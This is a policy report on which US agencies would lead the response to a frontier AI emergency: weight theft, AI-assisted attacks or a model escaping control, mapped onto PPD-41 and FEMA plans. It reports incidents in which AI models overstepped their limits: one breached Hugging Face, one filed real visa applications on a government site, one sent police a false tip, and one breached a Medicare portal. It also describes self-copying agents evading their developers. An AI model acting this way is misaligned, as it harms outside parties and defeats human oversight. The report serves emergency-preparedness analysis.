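# Who would lead the US response to a frontier AI emergency?

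## What is a frontier AI emergency, and what does a lead agency do?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision by browsing websites, running code and sending messages. If such a system becomes involved in a disaster, several parts of the US government will have reason to act, and someone will have to coordinate them. A 2016 presidential directive settled who does that for large cyberattacks, but nobody has settled it for every kind of emergency that a frontier model could cause.

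A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training one takes enormous computing power, prepared data and years of research, but running it afterward costs a tiny fraction as much. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without the developer's involvement and without the safeguards the developer puts around it.

### Three scenarios

In scenario A, a foreign state copies the weights of a frontier model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether the US government could handle such events, describes how this might happen. A company insider helps the foreign state get in. The developer had paused work on the model because its safeguards were not ready, but the foreign state continues the work and either uses the model against other countries or loses control of it. Because the developer still has its own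 copy, the theft causes no visible disruption. No one can take back the stolen copy, so most of the paper's advice on theft is about preventing it.

In scenario B, people use a model in an attack that causes mass harm. In the usual example, which is biological, a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with weapons, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around the refusals. The attack could also be on a power grid or a hospital network. The first people to notice are likely to be doctors or plant operators, who at that point have no particular reason to suspect AI.

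In scenario C, an AI system acts outside its developer's control and keeps running on outside computers. This is a form of loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system operate outside *anyone's* control, so a stolen model under the thief's control would not qualify. Where the system runs matters as much as the loss of control, because a developer can switch off an agent on its own servers but needs other people to stop copies on their machines, which may be abroad. Researchers have written a great deal about preventing this and, as Gruetzemacher notes, very little about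 what to do once it has happened.

Government staff have made a similar distinction. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon separated attacks on AI from harm caused by the use or failure of AI (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). Their list of attacks on AI includes model theft (scenario A). The second category covers both a model that helps a criminal make a bioweapon (B) and a model that malfunctions (C).

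The scenarios can overlap. Scenario A becomes scenario C if the thief cannot control the stolen model. When an unknown agent is breaking into companies from rented servers, responders may struggle in the first hours to tell whether it escaped from its developer, is being run by the foreign government that stole it, or is being used by a criminal with an ordinary paid account.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

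In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines the kind of event that could begin scenario C. ("Super Intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.) NIST is the government's standards institute, the NSA is its electronic intelligence agency, and CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends civilian networks.

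The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions breach explicit or implied limits that the operator set to keep the agents on task or under human oversight. The harm need not reach anyone outside the company. An action counts as instructed whether the order came from the operator or an enemy. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies regard its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

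A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If an agent found a working password for an outside server and a monitor halted the agent before it logged in, that would probably count as a near-miss.

The term "cybersecurity incident" is older and comes from federal statute. It covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without lawful authority, as well as violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by what it affects, computers or the data on them. A single event can therefore be both.

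In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had caused a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists it among recent breaches by "rogue AI agents".

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in October, in which a model crossed a boundary without hacking anything. Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The line is a little blurred,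 since the statute also mentions acceptable-use policies, and a lawyer could probably argue that the applications violated one. In Scenario A, by contrast, spies copy the weights from a server, which is plainly a cybersecurity incident, but the model itself does nothing.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

None of these definitions sets a minimum size for an emergency. The visa applications and an agent spreading across the world's data centres are both control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA say severity may depend on what the agent did and how far the effects reached, but they leave a scoring system to future work. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

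The nearest thing to a federal threshold is in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) on cyberattacks, published as the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Under the directive, ordinary policy is enough for most cyber incidents. A *significant* incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The test is therefore harm beyond the organisation that suffered the incident. Agencies must also switch to enhanced procedures when a significant incident demands more than their standing capacity, which is a rough test of scale.

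The third consideration is speed, which matters more for AI than the directive's drafters had reason to expect. For Wasil and colleagues, AI emergency preparedness concerns "time-sensitive" threats, and they warn that the government may have only days or weeks to respond effectively. Detection alone can take longer than that. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. An agent that copies itself could do much more damage in two months than a false tip.

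By these tests, scenario B is an emergency as soon as anyone recognises it. Scenario C becomes one when the copies spread faster than the developer can find them, or start to damage things that people depend on. Scenario A is harder to classify because on the day of the theft nobody outside the developer has been harmed, and whether it is an emergency depends on what the thief might do next. It could still qualify under PPD-41, which includes the word "likely", but someone would have to judge how likely that future harm is.

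The threshold for reporting an AI incident differs from the threshold for an emergency, and it can also be high. California requires developers to report certain AI incidents, but according to GovAI, officials there said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

### What a lead agency does

Suppose that late on a Saturday a developer's security staff discover that an agent has copied itself onto servers at several cloud companies. The first thing a lead agency provides is a number they can call to tell the government. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, said one reason for PPD-41 was that companies and citizens kept asking "who do I call for help?" *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would build AI oversight around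 a similar contact. Developers would report incidents to a government agency, which would then help change their security and safety procedures.

Next, the lead agency convenes everyone else. Under PPD-41, this happens in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body of the main agencies that can also bring in private companies, states and foreign partners. In our Saturday-night scenario, the group would need to include the developer and the cloud companies.

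The group then has to set priorities, which can conflict. Shutting down every known copy at once limits the damage, but leaving one running under close watch might show where the others are. A lead agency makes sure that somebody decides between these options before one company shuts down its copy while another is still watching its own.

Some steps will need powers the lead agency does not have. For example, it may have no authority to make an unwilling cloud company disconnect a customer. Its job is then to know who has that authority and ask them to use it. In PPD-41, the White House told lead agencies to identify any further resources or actions they need and recommend them to a policy group that reports up to the National Security Council.

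The lead agency also makes sure the public hears one consistent account, which under the directive means working with the affected company where possible. Afterwards, the agency answers for the result. This accountability gets little space in official documents, but it is a large part of what naming a lead changes, because Congress then knows whom to question.

A lead agency does not command the other agencies. The White House meant the coordination group to get them to work together, and the directive leaves their legal powers and chains of command unchanged. Each department keeps operational control of its own people and equipment. A lead that wants FBI agents at a data centre in Oregon has to ask the FBI for them, and if the FBI refuses, the lead can only escalate the dispute.

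A response can also have more than one lead agency. PPD-41 has three. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the threat response, which is mostly investigation: collecting evidence, identifying the culprit and disrupting further attacks. DHS leads the asset response, which helps victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. In a 2016 message, DHS compared a cyber incident to a suspicious fire, where the building's owner wants both firefighters and police. According to a DHS fact sheet, the roles are split because no single agency has all the authorities, capabilities and expertise that a significant cyber incident demands.

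The arson comparison fits Scenario C less well. In an arson case, the fire and the arsonist are separate, and so are the two jobs, but an escaped agent is both the fire and the arsonist. Deleting its copies disrupts the attacker, which sounds like the FBI's work, and cleans the victims' machines, which sounds like DHS's work. It also destroys evidence. PPD-41 assigns threat responders to act against the immediate threat and asset responders to reduce its impact, and a decision to delete the copies fits either task.

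### The missing designation

Many agencies already have relevant duties. The Treasury, for example, is to lead a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find software vulnerabilities and decides which fixes go out first (Horizon Launchpad, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and one of its vice chairs is building a system for developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

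A reporting system performs only the first of the lead agency's functions. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after the event, from response, which means containing and repairing the damage as it happens. It warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, makes the same point and adds that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

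Others have asked for a named lead. Wasil and colleagues called in 2024 for a clearer division of duties among agencies. In 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommended making CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, the interagency lead for AI risks, which implies that no agency already held that role. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. That may be enough if the doctrine is broad enough to cover a frontier AI emergency.

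PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident covers some of the scenarios better than others. The theft of weights from a company's servers fits the definition, so scenario A has lead agencies if the theft counts as significant. Scenario B fits if the weapon is malicious code, but not if it is a virus that infects people. Scenario C fits to the extent that the agent endangers computer systems, as it did at Hugging Face, but hardly fits if the agent only files forms or moves money through accounts it may lawfully use.

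The United States therefore lacks a designation made before the event that covers all three scenarios. The designation would also have to hold while responders are still unsure which scenario they face. The developer's security staff have to call someone on Saturday night, but investigators may need days to establish whether an agent's actions were uninstructed, and so whether there has been a control incident at all.

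## Which parts of the US government hold a piece of the job now?

Most of the current assignments come from two documents that President Trump signed in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers computer networks, software flaws and the testing of new models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. In October Trump added a task force. Together they give at least a dozen senior officials duties involving frontier AI, but none of the published duties is to lead the response to an emergency.

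### The order and the memorandum

The order gave several agencies 30 days to start strengthening networks against attack, and a smaller group 60 days to set up a system for testing new models. The testing begins with a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The NSA director then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump wrote into the order that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

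The agencies had until August 1 to design this framework. On September 9, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates were still asking Trump to publish it. Testing of this kind could help in an emergency, because responders would already know what a stolen or escaped model can do, but it does not give anyone the job of responding.

Horizon Launchpad, a newsletter from an organisation that places technical experts in government, says the agencies that deal with hacking got most of the work because frontier models had just transformed hacking. If the next shock is biological, Horizon expects different offices to take part. That is a weakness for emergency planning, since a division of labour built around one kind of danger may not suit the next.

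The White House memorandum comes closer to the subject. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss in AI systems, whether through malfunction or attack. But none of the memorandum's published tasks use the term. It may matter in a classified annex, which was due by early September. A secret assignment could work well for the military's own systems, but it would not help a developer's security staff decide whom to call. The definition also fits scenario C poorly, because an escaped agent that runs perfectly on somebody else's servers has suffered no loss of performance.

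Another passage requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. A developer that finds a dangerous fault might therefore be unable to switch off the military's copies on its own. It would have to find the right official at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and persuade that person to act.

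### Agency by agency

CISA and the FBI come closest to having an emergency job because PPD-41 gives the FBI and CISA's parent department roles in significant cyber incidents. The 2026 order gives CISA work to do before an incident. CISA was to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks and expand the supply of AI-enabled defensive tools. It was also to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. According to Horizon, CISA also runs an initiative that works with leading AI companies on cyber defence, so it should already have some of the contacts it would need in an emergency.

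The order does not name the FBI. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may be of little use against an agent that breaks in by itself. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and that a self-directed agent leaves no clear person to charge. The FBI could still investigate, because in the first hours nobody would know whether a person was behind the attack.

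The Treasury's role is new and grew out of Secretary Scott Bessent's part in the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which was due to be formed by July 2. On July 15, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch of a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services will share information about vulnerabilities. This group appears to be the clearinghouse.

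The clearinghouse might be useful in scenario C. It already decides which patches go out first, so it could slow an agent that is spreading through a flaw in common software. But its job is to find and fix flaws, so somebody else would have to track down the agent's copies. The Treasury does have a response role, but only in the financial sector, where its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection coordinates incident response. Banks under attack from an AI agent would therefore know whom to contact.

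The NSA has probably gained the most from the two documents. It decides which models count as covered frontier models, and its AI Security Center is to work with developers who want help protecting their technology. The help can include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking a system to find its weaknesses, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. All of this is relevant to scenario A, but nearly all of it comes before the theft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's testing role because the agency's director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Concentrating this role in the NSA has an advantage in an emergency, because at least one agency should know the most capable models well, but other responders would depend on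 the NSA to share what it knows.

Commerce has a larger role in practice than its formal duties suggest. The order only requires other agencies to consult Commerce's NIST about testing, and the memorandum does not mention Commerce. But Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, has relationships with the developers that most agencies lack. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

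The Commerce Department writes guidance on incidents through NIST. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on its May workshop. NIST's next steps include updating its guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what among "model developers, deployers, and users", a list that does not include government agencies.

Commerce also has export control powers, which the administration used in June to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to Horizon. Congress may give the department more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, one still a discussion draft, that would create an AI regulator inside Commerce with the power to block dangerous models.

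The order gives the Department of Energy no task, but the memorandum directs it to apply AI to national security missions, help plan secure computing facilities and help protect developers' technology. In a crisis, the department would be useful mostly for its 17 national laboratories. Three of them do nuclear weapons work and have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In scenario B, investigators would probably want scientists from those three within hours, but the department's published tasks don't include sending them.

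The White House would normally coordinate all these departments, traditionally through the National Security Council. The 2026 order gives the council no task of its own, although CISA must consult the national security adviser about its directives. Under the memorandum, the adviser reviews several documents, including a joint strategy on AI risk. Marco Rubio already has a heavy workload because he is both national security adviser and secretary of state.

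The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the order's drafting, and agencies must consult it at nearly every step. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, has also been a central figure in AI security, according to press reports that Horizon cites. Horizon cautions that power in the White House is somewhat informal and can shift quickly. A president can always pick a trusted person to lead once an emergency begins, and perhaps would, but that person would then have to learn which agency does what while responding to it.

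### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump has called it "morally binding". The commitments mainly cover how the companies police themselves, which might prevent some emergencies but does not settle who would handle the others.

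Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an under secretary of war who oversees research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also one of its leaders. The vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary are members too (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

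Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the project. That is a strange omission from a body that will advise on incidents, because CISA is the civilian agency with the most practice at helping victims of cyberattacks. CISA did help write the voluntary guidance on control incidents that came out later in October, so the administration has not excluded it from the subject entirely.

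The task force adopted its charter on October 15. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the federal government's responsibility, by the time the window closes around February 12, 2027.

It also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to conduct a separate study of risk. The council will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These topics match scenarios B and C fairly well. Model theft is not listed separately, though the council could reasonably include it under cybersecurity.

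Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on the accord. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. So the task force makes requests of companies as well as writing reports, and companies seem to take those requests seriously.

Nothing the administration has announced gives the task force authority to direct an emergency response. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes its job as assessing and recommending. The recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how Washington should respond to them. That includes the question of who leads, which the task force may answer in February. If an emergency came before then, Trump could well turn to this group,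 because so many of the relevant officials already sit on it. But under PPD-41, Clayton's office leads only intelligence support, and the other members would bring only their departments' existing powers.

### How a developer would warn the government

In early October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the task force's leaders told developers to report incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate late notification or weak corrective action. They set no penalty, and according to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

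At that meeting they asked Michael to design the process, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which includes "Notify Government" as the ninth of ten voluntary practices.

Michael does not appear to have issued the protocol yet. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that he was still working on it with AI companies in mid-November. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report, and that no federal law clearly requires them to report a breakout. In one case they describe, OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare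 statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. An agreed contact would have given OpenAI a better place to send the report, though it would not have prevented the delay.

State law fills only a little of the gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met it. A report to a state office also does not by itself bring in a federal agency.

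On November 12 the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Accounts differ on who would benefit from the offer. Emergent describes it as being for AI companies. Newsroom America describes it as being for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), drawing on Reuters, mentions operators in banking, energy and emergency services. Most of this reporting suggests that the offer is aimed mainly at victims. If so, it would do less for the developer whose agent did the hacking, the company responders would most need to hear from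 in scenario C.

Even a generous version would only be a recommendation to federal regulators, and it would not protect a company from lawsuits by the people it harmed. Developers might also be wary because Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, runs the FTC, which according to Emergent had earlier signalled possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. The law that underpins the sharing of cyber threat information also expires in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

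### Staff and money

CISA, which would do much of the practical work in a cyber emergency, lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026. By then it was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed one. The National Cyber Director's office had a few dozen staff, and some of those who worked on AI had just left. These figures come from Horizon, which runs a fellowship to bring AI experts into government and so has a reason to emphasize the shortage, but they are specific enough to take seriously. An office that small can convene meetings and draft policy, but it would struggle to run a response around the clock for several weeks without borrowing staff.

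The order relies on money Congress has already appropriated, and the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS also found it unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work, such as developing the benchmark.

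To address the shortage of experts, the memorandum calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of people outside government who can help with AI national security problems "as needed". This is the only published measure that resembles emergency capacity. During an incident, a few people who understand how a frontier model behaves could be more useful than a large number of general cyber staff. OPM had until early October to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, a target it could meet without recruiting anyone. The experts might also be hard to use in an emergency, because many of the people who know a given model best work for its developer and would be busy or have a conflict of interest.

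OPM is also expanding a programme that places cybersecurity specialists in federal agencies. Kupor runs OPM and helps lead the task force, so he is well placed to connect the reserve to any response plan the task force recommends.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026. The last column includes roles that agencies already had before the June documents.

| Agency or office | Main AI security task in 2026 | Role in an emergency |
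|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Lead the vulnerability clearinghouse; help design model testing | Coordinates incident response in the financial sector |
| NSA | Decide which models are covered frontier models; help willing developers protect their technology | No published lead role |
| CISA | Strengthen civilian federal networks; spread defensive tools | Helps victims of significant cyber incidents, as part of DHS |
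| Commerce | Test models through CAISSI; write voluntary incident guidance | No published lead role; can restrict exports of a model |
| Energy | Help plan secure computing; apply AI to security missions | No published AI role; has relevant scientists and laboratories |
| FBI | No task by name; the Justice Department is to prioritise AI-assisted computer crime | Leads the investigation of significant cyber incidents |
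| National Cyber Director | Advise on most of the order; help run the working group on the accord | No published lead role |
| National Security Council | No task in the order; the national security adviser reviews documents under NSPM-11 | Receives disputes that agencies cannot settle in a significant cyber incident |
| Director of National Intelligence | Prioritise intelligence on foreign AI; chair the Super Intelligence Force | Leads intelligence support in significant cyber incidents |
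| OPM | Begin setting up the expert reserve; expand cybersecurity hiring | Could supply outside experts once the reserve exists |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommend the federal role in AI; design incident reporting | No announced authority to direct a response |

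## Do the national response plans cover an AI incident?

The federal government has two sets of plans that could apply to an AI emergency, one for disasters of every kind and one for cyberattacks and computer failures. Neither has a published annex on AI, but both use broad definitions, so in most cases some official would have a duty to coordinate the response. The plans offer much less help in dealing with the AI model itself.

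### How all-hazards planning works

Different disasters create similar work. After a hurricane, an earthquake or a bombing, people need shelter, crews have to clear roads, and officials have to tell the public what is happening. Planners therefore write one general plan for these common tasks and add supplements for dangers that need a specialized response.

The current policy dates from the George W. Bush administration's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), which made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The secretary must coordinate federal resources in "terrorist attacks, major disasters, or other emergencies" if any of four conditions applies: another federal agency asks for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for help, more than one federal agency has become substantially involved, or the president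 orders it.

The United States therefore has a default coordinator for emergencies that nobody planned for. If the FBI were investigating an escaped agent while the NSA looked for its copies abroad, two agencies would already be substantially involved, and the secretary would have to coordinate even if no one yet knew what kind of emergency it was. But the directive does not define "other emergencies", so an official could reasonably doubt that a theft of weights with no visible damage is one.

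A default coordinator is still weaker than a lead agency chosen for AI emergencies. HSPD-5 does not change any agency's legal powers. The attorney general leads terrorism investigations, the defence secretary commands any troops, and the secretary of state coordinates the international side, which could be most of the response in scenario C. The directive also gives DHS no particular reason to prepare for AI emergencies, for example by keeping a list of the people at each developer who can shut down a model.

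HSPD-5 also called for a single all-hazards plan, which is now the National Response Framework. The fourth edition took effect in October 2019, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *National Response Framework*. FEMA, the disaster agency within DHS, called the framework "scalable, flexible and adaptable" (FEMA 2019). It is always in effect, and agencies use as much of it as an incident requires.

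Most practical help comes through 15 emergency support functions, which Johns Hopkins APL's *SWx TTX Glossary* describes as the structure for coordinating support between agencies. Each function groups agencies by a task that disasters often create. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, gives transportation, firefighting and mass care as examples. None is devoted to AI. The closest fit may be Emergency Support Function 14, which works with businesses and infrastructure owners. FEMA launched it in its present form in 2019, after the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. In scenario C, officials could use it to reach cloud companies, though it usually works to restore shops, fuel and power.

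### The annexes

FEMA uses incident annexes when a "unique threat or hazard" requires roles, tasks or resources that the general plans do not cover. A radiological emergency, for instance, needs specialists and equipment that a flood does not.

FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the working plan that federal agencies use under the framework, lists five of these annexes, which cover food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical incidents. None is about AI. FEMA has led planning for less familiar hazards, though, including space weather, according to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers.

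FEMA has also kept adding and revising plans. It issued its *Power Outage Incident Annex* in January 2025 and its *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* in April 2025. It keeps a few sensitive plans off its public website, so an unpublished AI plan could exist, but it would be of little use to a developer who had never seen it.

The operational plan also assumes a kind of emergency that AI may not produce. FEMA expects federal agencies to support states, tribes or territories that have run out of resources, or to act where they have direct authority. An AI agent spreading through rented servers might never overwhelm a single county, in which case no governor would have an obvious reason to ask for federal help.

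For incidents like that, the president does not have to declare a disaster under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law. Another directive, PPD-44, provides for lead agencies for specific types of incident, and the lead can use the framework's support functions if the agencies that help are reimbursed. The president could therefore name a lead for AI emergencies without creating a new system.

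FEMA often helps with disasters that have no Stafford Act declaration. The president or the Homeland Security Secretary can ask it to coordinate, and it deployed 11 times to such disasters in 2022 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

### The cyber plan, step by step

PPD-41, the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), is more specific about who leads, and it defines a cyber incident broadly. The definition covers any event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. It does not require a human attacker, and the preamble mentions malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. An AI agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative can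 therefore cause a cyber incident, even if it is difficult to prosecute anyone for it.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out a procedure for carrying out the directive. CISA's draft revision, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), describes the decisions officials make, starting with rating the incident's severity from 0 to 5. The descriptions below follow Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, and the last column follows CISA's draft.

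| Level | Meaning | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | The plan does not apply |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | The plan does not apply |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | Agencies may use parts of the plan |
| 3, orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy | Counts as a significant cyber incident; agencies normally use the whole plan |
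| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | Same as level 3 |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | Same as level 3 |

The Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials, sets the score. Its members usually include the Justice, Defense, Treasury, Energy and Commerce departments, DHS, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. They agree on the score by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. Under CISA's draft, they are to consider the impact on the nation, threat intelligence, the geopolitical context and the knowledge of agencies responsible for the affected industries.

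That list does not include an assessment of an AI model, although this could matter more than anything that is on it. Suppose an agent has broken into three small companies. The damage so far might justify level 1. But if the agent can find new vulnerabilities by itself and copy itself to a new server every few minutes, level 4 might be more appropriate. Commerce could bring in its AI testing centre to advise on this, but the committee would have to think to ask.

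Once an incident reaches level 3, officials decide whether to set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. One forms if the Cyber Response Group or a senior National Security Council committee orders it, or if any two agencies that usually sit on the Cyber Response Group request it together. A coordination group *must* form when a significant incident affects infrastructure that the Homeland Security Secretary has listed as able to cause a regional or national catastrophe if it fails. The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) does not include AI development among its industries. An AI developer would probably count as part of information technology, which DHS is responsible for, but an attack on it would automatically trigger a coordination group only if the secretary had listed that company.

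Inside the group, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence keep their separate lead roles and coordinate the timing of each step. They refer disputes they cannot settle to the Cyber Response Group. When the group dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a review, with a report due within 30 days.

CISA's draft may restrict outside participation too much. PPD-41 allows private companies to join the coordination group as appropriate, whereas in the draft, CISA expects non-federal participation only "in limited circumstances". In an ordinary hack, this protects secret intelligence and keeps the group small. But in an AI emergency, the AI developer's engineers could understand the attacker best. CISA could still consult them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, but they might be absent when the agencies choose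 priorities.

### What happened to the 2024 update

CISA published its draft in December 2024. It contained the first proposed changes to the plan since 2016, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Public comment closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. No final version appears to have been published, and Matthews still described the update as a draft in late November 2026. The plan in force therefore appears to be the 2016 version, which came out six years before ChatGPT.

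A final version might not have helped much with AI. The main text of the draft does not mention AI, even though CISA wrote the update partly to reflect changes in cyber threats. But a final version would have given agencies an agreed procedure for the decisions described above.

In November 2026, CISA gave its staff guidance on major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This could help CISA's senior officials move faster, but internal guidance does not apply to the FBI or a developer.

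### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The administration recognised in 2025 that the existing guidance needed work. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short passage on "AI Incident Response", which recommends three main changes:

- NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry to bring AI into the standards, response frameworks and equipment that incident teams use, such as the "fly-away kits" they take to a victim's site.
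- CISA would revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident, so that security chiefs consult their agency's chief AI officer, CAISI and others.
- The Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

Elsewhere in the plan, the administration asked DHS to lead a new centre for sharing AI security information among operators of critical infrastructure.

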